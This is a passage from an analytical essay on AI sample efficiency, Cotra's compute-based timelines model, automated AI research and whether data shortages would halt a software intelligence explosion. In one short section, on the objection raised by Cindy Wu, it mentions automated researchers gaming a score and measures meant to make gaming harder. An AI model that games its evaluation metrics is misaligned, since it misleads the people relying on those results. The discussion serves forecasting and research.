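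Freelance work usually requires less learning on the job, because a freelancer often starts with little more than a brief and leaves when the project is done. If learning on the job were the main thing models lacked, they should do well at freelance work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on a test of real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web applications, in which human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's. The best agent matched the professional on 2.5 per cent of projects when the test first came out, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 per cent. That rise was fast and didn't depend on models that keep learning after deployment. But Claude Fable 5 still fell short on about five projects in six, which suggests that Greenblatt was right that other weaknesses matter too, and a model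 that learned on the job would still start with those weaknesses.

### New theorems

AI systems solved open problems in 2026, disproving Bouchard's claim that language models never produce correct new ideas. One was the cycle double cover conjecture, which OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving. The conjecture dates from the 1970s and concerns networks of points and lines in which no single line is the only connection between two parts. The conjecture is that one can always choose a collection of closed loops so that every line lies on exactly two of them. In a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces do this because each edge borders two faces. Mathematicians had tried for decades to prove the conjecture for every such network.

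No training text contained the proof, so the model had to find a new argument rather than retrieve one. In that sense, the result is evidence of fluid intelligence as well as of extensive mathematical knowledge. It also fits Byrnes's remark about samples, because there were no earlier proofs of the conjecture for the model to learn from, efficiently or not.

For the same reason, the result is poor evidence about learning at work. A mathematical problem is stated completely and each step can be checked by logic, so the model needs neither outside information nor months of feedback. A slow learner can therefore be an excellent mathematician if its training gave it the right methods and it has enough computation to search. Sol had already solved the conjecture when OpenAI was trying to explain Sol's low scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that ordinary people can finish.

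GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, shows a similar imbalance in everyday use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that it solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. He recommends it for work that users can set up so that it doesn't have to work this out. Mathematics is one example, because the statement of a conjecture specifies what would count as success. A manager's request usually leaves some of this unstated, and an employee fills in the rest from what she has learned about the manager.

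## How the distinction changes forecasts of human-level AI

Where the data exists, developers can make up for slow learning with more computation, and they can afford more of it every year. On this view, inefficient learning only delays human-level AI, and a forecaster has to work out by how much. The best-known attempt is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra asked when somebody would be able to afford the computation to train a single model with that effect.

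### From the brain to a training run

Cotra used the brain to estimate how much computation the finished model would need while working. She then estimated separately what it would take to train a model of that size:

training FLOP = F × D × H

F is the computation the model uses per subjective second, the time it needs to take in as much as a person does in one second (three or four words, if it is reading). D is the number of data points it learns from. H, the horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds of experience per data point.

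Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, works through the report's central values in a comment on Cotra's post *Draft report on AI timelines*. Counting how often synapses fire suggests the brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second, though the true figure could easily be a hundred times lower. Cotra guessed a model built with 2020 methods would need ten times as many, so F is 10^16.

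The next step is to convert F to a number of parameters. A typical network performs 1 to 100 operations per parameter each time it runs, and it would have to run 0.1 to 10 times a second to keep up with human speech and reactions. That makes 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second, so the model would have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. Cotra centred her estimate on 3 × 10^14, which is close to the number of synapses in the brain.

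Cotra took the data requirement from the scaling laws of the time. She assumed that D grows in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.8, and for a model of this size the central estimate is about 10^13 data points. Multiplying the central values gives

10^16 × 10^13 × H = H × 10^29 FLOP

Cotra's distributions centre on about H × 10^30. Shah suspects that his estimate differs because he multiplied medians, while she combined whole ranges of values.

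Only F describes the trained model in use. If H is one second, training takes 10^30 operations. The trained model would use that many in about 3 million years (10^14 seconds) of working at human speed. Cotra estimated that a person takes about 32 years (10^9 seconds) to reach peak productivity. In her central case, the learner therefore needs 100,000 times as much experience as a person. That happens to be close to the ratio of the text today's open models train on to the text a person takes in.

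### The length of a lesson

H is hard to estimate because it depends on how soon a developer can tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. If the model predicts text, the developer can check each prediction against the next token. If it answers customers' calls, the result may not be clear until the call ends a few minutes later, and if it runs a company, the result might take a year. Since H multiplies everything else, training with feedback that takes a year requires about 30 million times as much computation as training with feedback that takes a second.

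Cotra called the length of each lesson her biggest source of uncertainty and split it into three cases. The median training requirement is 10^31 FLOP if lessons last about half a minute, 3 × 10^34 FLOP if they last about nine hours, and 10^38 FLOP if they last about a year.

Whether inefficient learning matters depends on what the model has to do. In 2020 Cotra thought models trained on short tasks could take over more than 5 per cent of paid work, including customer service and much routine coding. But she thought a single model could transform the economy only if it learned new skills about as efficiently as a person, because it would have to replace people in jobs nobody had trained it for, or do research in fields that were changing as it worked.

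Cotra did not expect researchers to write such an efficient learning method by hand, because the standard training method had hardly improved in sample efficiency over decades. She expected them to get it through meta-learning, as Garg and colleagues later did on a small scale. Her forecast therefore still requires efficient learning, but developers can produce it through inefficient training. They may need a very large amount of it, because comparing how well two networks learn a trade may mean watching each of them learn it for months.

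Cotra, for example, estimated that training a network to learn unfamiliar video games as quickly as people do would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP and cost 200 million dollars at 2020 prices, assuming 3 billion parameters and one-hour lessons. She thought this expense explained why nobody had done it. GPT-6 Astra has since learned the games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than a typical person. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, its training didn't include lessons that lasted for years. Those games are small, but the result is some evidence that fast learning doesn't require the longest lessons.

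Cotra gave several reasons why training on shorter tasks might be enough. A supervisor can reward behaviour that will pay off later, as parents praise a child for brushing her teeth. A long decision may consist of short reasoning steps that a model can learn one at a time. OpenAI Five trained on Dota with a horizon of about two minutes, although a match lasts about twenty, and its excellent close fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

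The average length of a lesson also depends heavily on how much practice is needed for skills that take a long time to carry out. Suppose a fixed share of the training data goes to skills that take a second, the same share of what remains goes to skills that take ten seconds, and so on in tenfold steps up to 32 years. The average lesson then lasts 15 minutes if the share is 80 per cent, and 4.4 years if it is 20 per cent.

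### Anchoring to a lifetime

A person offers a simpler way to estimate training. If the brain performs 10^15 operations a second for 10^9 seconds, growing up takes

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP

This is a millionth of the 10^30 that Cotra's main method gives for one-second lessons. A factor of 10 comes from assuming that the model takes more computation to run than a brain, and the remaining factor of 100,000 comes from assuming that it learns from more experience. Choosing between the two anchors therefore mostly means deciding whether AI will need about as much experience as a person or as much as today's networks do.

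Cotra raised the lifetime figure to about 10^28 FLOP, partly because machines usually fall short of nature's designs and partly because developers had already come close to 10^24 without transforming the economy. She gave this anchor a weight of 5 per cent. Google's language model PaLM, which Epoch AI estimates took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, passed the unadjusted figure in 2022, also without transforming the economy.

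Cotra gave the three versions of the main method a combined 65 per cent. She gave 10 per cent to a version with only as many parameters as the genome has bytes. Another 10 per cent went to the possibility that developers would have to match all the computation in animal brains since neurons evolved, about 10^41 FLOP. The last 10 per cent was for the possibility that even this was too low.

Cotra then estimated what developers could afford. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach 1 billion dollars in 2025 and then double every two years until it approached 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP. From all this, she estimated an 8 per cent chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2030, 47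 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100, with a median of 2052. She did not expect data to be the bottleneck, though she was far from certain.

### How better training can push the forecast back

In March 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues reported that the language model Chinchilla beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher because it had learned from more text. Gopher was four times as large, but both models took the same amount of computation to train. Anyone could now get a better model for the same money, which ought to bring human-level AI closer.

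In Cotra's model it does the opposite. Jacob Hilton, an AI researcher, pointed out that Chinchilla's data requirement grows in direct proportion to the number of parameters, and not as the 0.8 power. For a model 100,000 times larger than those of the day, the difference is

100,000^(1 − 0.8) = 10

so training would take ten times as much computation, and the forecast would move back by a few years. Kokotajlo objected that the discovery should shorten timelines, since developers could now reach any given level of performance with less computation. The blogger nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, explained how both could be right. The number of parameters in Cotra's model comes from the brain and doesn't change when somebody finds a way to do more with fewer. The forecast keeps waiting for a "sufficiently expensive model", however good the cheaper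 ones become.

A forecaster can correct for this by lowering the number of parameters, as Kokotajlo suggested, but then has to choose a number that is no longer based on the brain. Hilton thought the actual saving was too small to bring the forecast date forward by several years. nostalgebraist acknowledged that Cotra's range for the data requirement already included data growing in direct proportion to parameters, so the finding mattered less than it first seemed.

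There is good reason to think the brain's parameter count is too high a target. A commenter on Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* observes that it is very hard for an animal to double its data. A developer who can get more data more easily would choose a smaller network and train it for longer, as Meta did with Llama 3. The leading models already prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and if Patel's rough figure of 5 trillion parameters is right, these models are about 60 times smaller than Cotra's central model.

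### How the forecast fared

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten says he thinks Cotra was right about nearly everything except the date. Progress did come from larger training runs, and she roughly predicted the growth in spending and the fall in prices. But by her numbers, effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. It actually grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, because physical computation grew by a factor of 3.6 and better algorithms multiplied that by 3.0.

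Most of the error was in the rate of algorithmic progress, which Cotra had expected to be about 30 per cent a year but was 200 per cent. She had written that she spent less time on this than on any other part of the model. Her main source measured how quickly researchers had reduced the computation needed to match an image classifier from 2012, and she rounded its rate down. Alexander argues that this task was already easy by then, with few large reductions in computation left to find, while work at the frontier offered many more. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, the forecast moved to 2030.

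A rough calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020. If effective compute grew at a constant rate from there, it would reach the median requirement for each anchor in approximately the years below.

| Anchor | FLOP required with 2020 methods | Year at 3.6-fold growth | Year at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime, adjusted | 10^28 | 2029 | 2025 |
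| Lessons of about half a minute | 10^31 | 2034 | 2028 |
| Lessons of about nine hours | 3 × 10^34 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Lessons of about a year | 10^38 | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2052 | 2037 |

By this calculation, developers passed the adjusted lifetime figure in 2025. Cotra's own dates were later because she expected growth to slow. AI has not yet had the effect of an industrial revolution, so the low weight she gave the lifetime anchor still looks reasonable.

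Alexander slightly understates the effect of lesson length when he says it hardly matters over a range of twelve orders of magnitude. Going from half-minute lessons to year-long ones adds seven years even at the faster rate. The time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, are based on how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's H is how long a model in training waits for useful feedback. Alexander treats the two as the same and concludes that Cotra's shortest case is now ruled out because models can do tasks that take people hours. But a model may learn from short lessons and still manage long tasks, so METR's results don't exclude the short case.

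### What inefficiency costs in years

The same arithmetic gives a simple estimate of the delay. Suppose an AI system needs k times as much computation to learn something as a more efficient learner would, and the computation available for a training run grows by a factor of g each year. After t years, developers have g^t times as much. They have made up for the inefficiency when g^t = k, so

delay = log k / log g years

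For k = 100, the delay is about 3 years if g is 4.5 and 5 years if g is 2.5. Each further tenfold increase in k adds the same number of years as the one before.

| Extra computation needed (k) | Delay at g = 2.5 | Delay at g = 3.6 | Delay at g = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 years | 1.8 years | 1.5 years |
| 100 | 5.0 years | 3.6 years | 3.1 years |
| 10,000 | 10.1 years | 7.2 years | 6.1 years |
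| 1,000,000 | 15.1 years | 10.8 years | 9.2 years |

People who expect computing power to keep growing can agree that AI learns very inefficiently and still expect human-level AI soon. Inefficiency that would keep a person out of any career delays a developer by only a few years, because growth in computing makes up for it.

The largest assumption is that the data exists. If the model needs more computation because it needs more examples, someone has to supply those examples. Kim and colleagues cite a figure of about 3 per cent a year for growth in the stock of web text. If the model needed 100 times as much new text and could get it only from the web, the same formula with g = 1.03 would give a delay of 156 years. For a game that a computer can simulate, the supply of data grows as fast as the computation. Most jobs lie somewhere between these two cases, and the formula can't be used to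 work out where.

It also assumes that growth continues. If a training run costs 1 billion dollars today and the price of computation halves every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, a run 100 times larger would cost about 43 billion dollars in three years at g = 4.5. A large company might manage that, but a run 10,000 times larger would cost 1.8 trillion dollars in six years. The table therefore understates long delays unless prices fall much faster or algorithms improve. Better algorithms reduce k, but a forecaster who uses 10.7 for g has already counted them.

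Finally, k is a ratio of computation, which can be much smaller than the ratio of data. One commenter on Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* estimates that the language areas of the brain perform about 10^22 operations by adulthood, compared with 3 × 10^23 for training GPT-3. The ratio of computation is therefore 30, although GPT-3 was trained on about 1,000 times as much text as a person reads. At g = 4.5, a factor of 30 corresponds to a delay of 2.3 years and a factor of 1,000 to 4.6 years. Byrnes doubts that GPT-3 and those brain areas do the same job, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that ratios of text and practice are a poor guide to the delay.

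### Opposite conclusions from the same gap

Yarrow Bouchard put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) before the end of 2032 at well under 0.1 per cent, and thought even 1 in 10,000 might be too high. Bouchard relied heavily on the estimate that people learn StarCraft more than 2,500 times as fast as AlphaStar. According to the formula, a 2,500-fold gap would take between 5.2 years (at g = 4.5) and 8.5 years (at g = 2.5) to close. Bouchard wrote in late 2025, so the gap would close between 2031 and 2034 if a learner as efficient as a person could have reached human level on the computers of 2025.

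That condition is very uncertain, but the calculation shows that slow learning alone can't justify so much confidence. Bouchard's other arguments would have to justify it, and the one about generalisation has held up badly in 2026. To get from missing data to odds of 1,000 to 1, one must be nearly certain that nobody will find a way round the shortage within seven years.

Steven Byrnes also thinks that today's methods learn inefficiently, but he draws almost the opposite conclusion about hardware. He reasons that if the brain can learn from so little data, some algorithm must make this possible, and whoever finds it may not need a large data centre. In *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, he argues that 10^14 operations a second, about what one gaming graphics card can perform, is a very conservative upper limit on what human-level AI needs.

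This estimate mostly covers the computation needed to run such a system. If the system learned from as much experience as a person and used 10^14 operations a second for 10^9 seconds, training would take 10^23 FLOP. One card that performs 8.3 × 10^13 operations a second would need 38 years to do this, but 1,000 cards at full speed would need two weeks.

Several commenters think Byrnes's figure is much too low. One points out that each neuron connects to only a small fraction of the neurons around it, whereas graphics cards are fast only when they multiply full grids of numbers. This commenter estimates that moving the data through memory would take about 100 cards. Another, who designs hardware for running AI models, estimates 960 data-centre chips, costing perhaps 50 million dollars. Byrnes replies that a programmer wouldn't need to copy the brain neuron by neuron, since a group of 100 neurons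 might do what a few lines of code could do directly. Even the highest estimate, 50 million dollars, is a small expense for a leading AI company.

The forecast therefore depends less on hardware than on whether and when someone finds the algorithm, which can't be predicted from the growth of data centres. A discovery that reduced k from a million to 1 would have the same effect as 9 years of growth at g = 4.5. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, criticised Cotra's forecast on similar grounds in 2021. He expected that if the current approach was going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find a new one well before then. Alexander concludes that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner, but that the faster progress came from the existing approach.

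Kokotajlo noticed a difficulty for people who, like him, expected AI soon. In a 2021 discussion of his essay on birds and planes, he granted that AI might not need to learn efficiently in the long run, when developers would have vast amounts of computation. But he argued that if AI arrives within a few years, developers will not have much more computation than they do now, so the AI must be fairly efficient. If physical computation grows by a factor of g = 4.5 each year, it can increase by at most 4.5^3, or about 90 times, in three years. Anyone who forecasts AI in three years but thinks the remaining shortfall is larger than that has to expect better algorithms as well.

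Kokotajlo counted this as a point for the sceptics but gave reasons to doubt that it was decisive. The scaling laws show how to divide a budget between a larger model and more data, but not how good a model has to be before it is useful. People he trusted also told him that known tricks could already save a factor of 100 or more. His opponent in the discussion offered odds of 10 to 1 that nobody would match GPT-3 within a year for $1,000 of computation. When Kokotajlo asked for the same odds against a hundredfold saving by 2030, his opponent declined because he was not 90 per cent sure it wouldn't happen.

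Others expect that developers can simply keep scaling up. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) assumes no improvement in algorithms over 20 to 50 years and finds a reasonable chance that training runs costing 1 to 100 billion dollars would match people at all tasks except those hardest to train for. It estimates that a model would need at most 2 × 10^16 parameters to match anything a brain can do within a second, and that chains of such steps could make up longer thoughts. The estimate is weakest on data, because the number of examples needed ranges from 10^12 to 10^26. People could label only a tiny fraction of those, so nearly all would have to come from recorded data, simulation or self-play.

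The recent record favours this group. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) revisits Todd's March 2025 prediction that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: pre-training, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better software around agents. All four have so far, and his forecasts for the end of 2026 were too low. None of the four requires a model to learn as efficiently as a person. Forecasters who expected inefficient learning to stop progress by now were wrong, though scaling may still not reach the jobs for which no data exists.

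### What each forecast is about

Published dates for human-level AI refer to quite different achievements.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | One model could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution | Median 2052 |
| Bouchard, late 2025 | AI learns quickly from little data, as people do | Under 0.1% by end of 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if this century |
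| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Median 2047, if this century |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | An AI company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human ones without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

Under the panel's definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and running it may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. How the system learned and what its training cost don't matter. The human benchmark is performance in 2025, so a system trained at enormous expense to do the jobs of 2025, but unable to learn anything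 new, could in principle qualify, though Bouchard would not call it AGI.

Even so, many of those jobs include learning. A consultant has to understand a new client within days, and the system would have to do this better than she does. A definition based on tasks therefore still requires some ability to learn, and the broader the list of tasks, the more ability it requires. The experts may have had this in mind when they gave late dates, though the published medians don't show it.

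The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 is also conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance. Multiplying this by the 50 per cent chance that the median implies gives about a 40 per cent chance by 2050. Waiting for a majority of experts to agree may itself add some years.

The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, avoids the question of learning efficiency in another way, by extrapolating from what AI already does. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for a narrower milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe their preferred method for forecasting this milestone. They estimate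 how long AI's boost to engineers' productivity takes to double (the boost is 0.5 if AI makes engineers 1.5 times as productive), then extend the trend to the level they think full automation requires. The trend already reflects any inefficiency in how the models learned, but the method works only as long as developers can keep compensating for that inefficiency at the same rate.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their dates forward sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They relied mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. They calculated that AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7, an outcome that had less than a 4 per cent chance in the most aggressive version of their August model. METR would not be surprised if the total speedup were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, so the evidence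 is less precise than the forecast dates. The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development, and they depend on how far AI can speed up its own improvement, which the next section discusses.

Cotra's model gives a rough estimate of how many years the choice of definition adds to a forecast. If the milestone is a set of tasks that a model can learn from quick feedback, half-minute lessons may be enough. If it is the ability to learn a new profession as a person does, training may need year-long lessons. The second milestone would come 7 years later than the first at the recent growth rate, and 13 years later at the rate Cotra expected. In the 2021 discussion, Kokotajlo's opponent put all the weight on short lessons in his own version of the model, which moved his median about ten years earlier, to 2041. Kokotajlo's version gave 2031 with the same weights, because the two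 had also changed other numbers.

A difference in definition can therefore account for about a decade, but not for the widest disagreement in the table. Being better than top experts at virtually all tasks is a harder test than beating professionals at the 90th percentile in office work. Yet Lifland and colleagues give the harder test a substantial chance of being met before 2028, while the panel's median for the easier one is around 2050. Much happened in the half year between the two forecasts, but they differ mainly on how fast AI will improve. The panel's short-term forecasts suggest that it expected too little progress. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. METR measured a model at 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey had closed.

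## Whether inefficient learners can invent better ones

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel attributes a two-step plan to the leading AI laboratories. They would first use today's data-hungry models to automate AI research. The automated researchers would then discover how to train models on as little data as a person needs. Those models would take over the jobs that developers can't prepare a model for in advance. If the plan works, today's inefficiency is temporary. The AI Futures Project's forecast of automated AI researchers in 2027 covers only the first step.

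Patel used to reject this plan. In December 2025 he thought it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people had worked on for most of a century. In June 2026 he left the question for a later essay, and by November, when he took it up in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he had changed his mind. He now thinks AI systems will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and that by 2030 the resulting progress will produce AI at least as good as the best experts in every field.

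An inefficient learner might invent a better one, because inventors often build things that can do what they cannot. AlphaZero's programmers could not have beaten it at Go, and evolution produced human learning without understanding anything. An automated researcher has to propose changes to a training method, test them and recognise which ones help. Whether it can do this without being a fast learner depends on what research involves.

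### Research as a job for a slow learner

Research may depend more than any other work on learning from little data. Nobody can train a model on examples of a discovery that nobody has made, and some feedback is very scarce. For example, a method that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one, and researchers learn to predict which methods will work at scale partly by watching large training runs succeed or fail. A laboratory can afford only a few runs at its largest scale each year. A person can learn something from each run, but a learner that needed thousands would never see enough.

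Forethought accepts part of this argument. Developers have plenty of code to train on but few records that show research taste, the sense of which questions and ideas are worth pursuing. If reinforcement learning keeps generalising poorly, automating AI research may require separate training data for most parts of a large and varied workflow. Forethought thinks this could significantly delay the first step of the plan.

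Patel changed his mind mainly because of mathematics, where models went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. He quotes Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields of mathematics. But Patel thinks this matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand their subject, while an AI company mostly wants a training recipe that works and can measure whether one does.

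Patel's example is the transformer, published in 2017. Other researchers had already identified attention as a way to pass information along a sequence, and Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. A system that kept combining known ideas and testing the results might have found it sooner, even if it didn't learn unusually fast.

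Sample efficiency is also easy to score, since a computer can measure how much text a learner needs to reach a given loss or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar game. The experiments can be fairly small, too. In *q0*, the project that achieved a 13-fold data saving, Mandal and colleagues processed 96 billion tokens with models of 1.8 billion parameters. By the usual rule, that takes about

6 × 1.8 × 10^9 × 96 × 10^9 ≈ 10^21 FLOP

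A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would take a month to do this, so a laboratory that set aside 10,000 chips could run more than 300 such experiments a day.

The difficulty is choosing which results to trust. Training a model on grid patterns before text seemed to make learning more efficient, but Stern and colleagues found that the benefit disappeared with better starting values or more text. An automated researcher could produce hundreds of similarly promising results a day, and a laboratory could test only a few of them at full scale.

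The researcher Cindy Wu raised a related objection to Patel's essay, that most of the work lies in defining a score that a system can't game. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replies that a real improvement in learning shows up on many measures at once. That makes gaming harder, because a trick that raises one score usually leaves the others unchanged. Comparing many measures doesn't help a laboratory predict which small-scale results will hold at large scale, however.

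### What automated research has achieved so far

OpenAI's agents can already do a good deal of research work, but their results are uneven. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, the company now has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue, but the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In its November follow-up, as reported in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models.

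A laboratory can speed up its progress by automating only part of its research. Even agents with poor research taste can do the measurable work if people choose the questions. The best outside evidence that this is happening is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises how METR reached this conclusion. Over 11 weeks, a small team examined internal data on models, compute and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and the team tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of it. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies'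 models. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the conclusion.

The finding surprised even people who expected AI to speed up research. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

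Ajeya Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling overall progress requires far more than twice as much research labour. Progress comes partly from more computation and partly from better software. If each used to supply half of it and computation keeps growing at its old rate, software progress has to triple to double the total:

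0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2

Finding better software takes computation for experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so software progress grows with the square root of labour. Tripling progress would then take 3^2 = 9 times as much labour. Since each improvement is harder to find than the last, she raises the estimate to about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

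This calculation magnifies errors in METR's estimate. Before the last adjustment, the same steps imply that a total speedup of 1.4 would require about 3 times the labour, and a speedup of 2.9 would require 23 times. The calculation still shows why a large increase in automated labour may speed up progress only modestly, since researchers who work ten times as fast still have to wait for experiments to finish.

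Most other published figures measure how much researchers use AI. Patel cites Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports that Claude led more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values OpenAI researchers' use of agents at the prices customers pay. These figures show how quickly laboratories are handing work to AI, but a researcher whose agents use twice as many tokens may not discover twice as much. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such measures.

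### Forethought's case for continued acceleration

If automated research becomes good enough to drive progress largely by itself, AI systems could improve AI software faster and faster without much more hardware. Forethought examines whether a shortage of data would stop this software intelligence explosion.

Forethought starts from the moment when a company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers, using no AI developed after 2020. At that point the AI systems will be faster, more numerous and better informed than people, but probably still worse at learning from little data. Forethought expects them to reach parity by relying heavily on what people have already written.

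An intelligence explosion doesn't itself require a growing supply of data. Forecasts of one extrapolate improvements in software, which let developers reach the same performance with less computation and data. Researchers need to run more experiments to find these improvements, but they can reuse the same data.

If AI systems invented a better learning method, they would then face what Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the transformer because they have read millions of tutorials, blog posts, forum answers and programs that use it. No such material would exist for a newly invented replacement, and a model that learns inefficiently wouldn't understand the new method deeply from a handful of papers. So AI could fall below human level at techniques it invented, even if it matched people at the techniques it learned from them.

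Developers could have AI write a large and varied set of examples for each new technique, but that would take computation, and examples written by AI often teach less than examples written by people. They could also improve in-context learning or the training method. Once models learn as efficiently as people, a few good papers are enough to teach them a technique. Until then, a laboratory has to do the extra work of teaching its models or leave a promising technique unused, and either choice slows progress.

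Improving the data also becomes harder once AI is better than the people who supply it, because filtering text and paying experts draw on skill that already exists. To go further, AI could think about a problem for much longer than usual and train the next model on the result. Forethought thinks this will work, because it is easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it.

Forethought concludes that these problems will slow the explosion but won't stop it from accelerating, because they lengthen every stage by roughly the same proportion. If each generation of AI would otherwise have taken less time to develop than the last, that remains true when every generation takes 50 per cent longer. Forethought would be surprised if the problems more than doubled the time the explosion takes.

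The arithmetic is right, but the handicap probably isn't constant at first. Most of what people have written about AI is still useful after the first new technique, but much of it may be obsolete after the fifth. The table shows how many months each generation takes, assuming that without the handicap each would take 80 per cent as long as the one before.

| Generation | No handicap | Constant 50% delay | Delay rises from 0 to 20% to 50%, then stays there |
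|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 18.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 9.6 | 14.4 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

With a rising delay, progress hardly accelerates for three generations, and observers might think the explosion had failed. Acceleration resumes once the delay stops growing. If the handicap kept multiplying development time by a further factor of 1.25 or more each generation, it would cancel the gain and progress would never accelerate.

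Forethought's claim therefore depends on the handicap levelling off. This is plausible for the paradigm tax, because the amount of human writing to lose is limited and better learning methods would remove the tax. It is less certain for data quality. AI can check a proof or a program's speed no matter how advanced the work is, but judging whether a research direction is promising may get harder as the research moves further from anything people understand.

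Forethought also concedes that some software improvements help only when developers train with more computation, which hardly grows in a software explosion. It says that if such improvements account for half of recent software progress, losing them could very plausibly prevent an explosion. Forethought counts this as a shortage of computation, so the concession doesn't contradict the claim about data, but it makes that claim narrower than it might sound.

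### Two conditions for an explosion

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when automated research would keep accelerating. The model's two main quantities are capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of research AI produces per unit of inference compute on those tasks.

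Efficiency here means how much research a trained model does per chip, not its sample efficiency. A model that needed a million times as much text as a person would still count as highly efficient if it did a lot of research per chip. Doing a task better with the same resources also counts as a gain in efficiency, because Tadepalli treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within a task.

The tasks that make up research complement one another, so having ten times as many programs written is of limited use if nobody has designed more experiments. Tadepalli combines AI labour X and human labour L with the formula

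R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. The formula applies as long as AI labour is plentiful enough that people wouldn't produce more by returning to the automated tasks. With his value of 0.61 for σ, the formula gives these outputs, as multiples of what the human researchers would produce alone.

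| Amount of AI labour | AI can do half the tasks | AI can do nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the human labour | 4.3 | 11 |
| 100 times the human labour | 5.5 | 68 |

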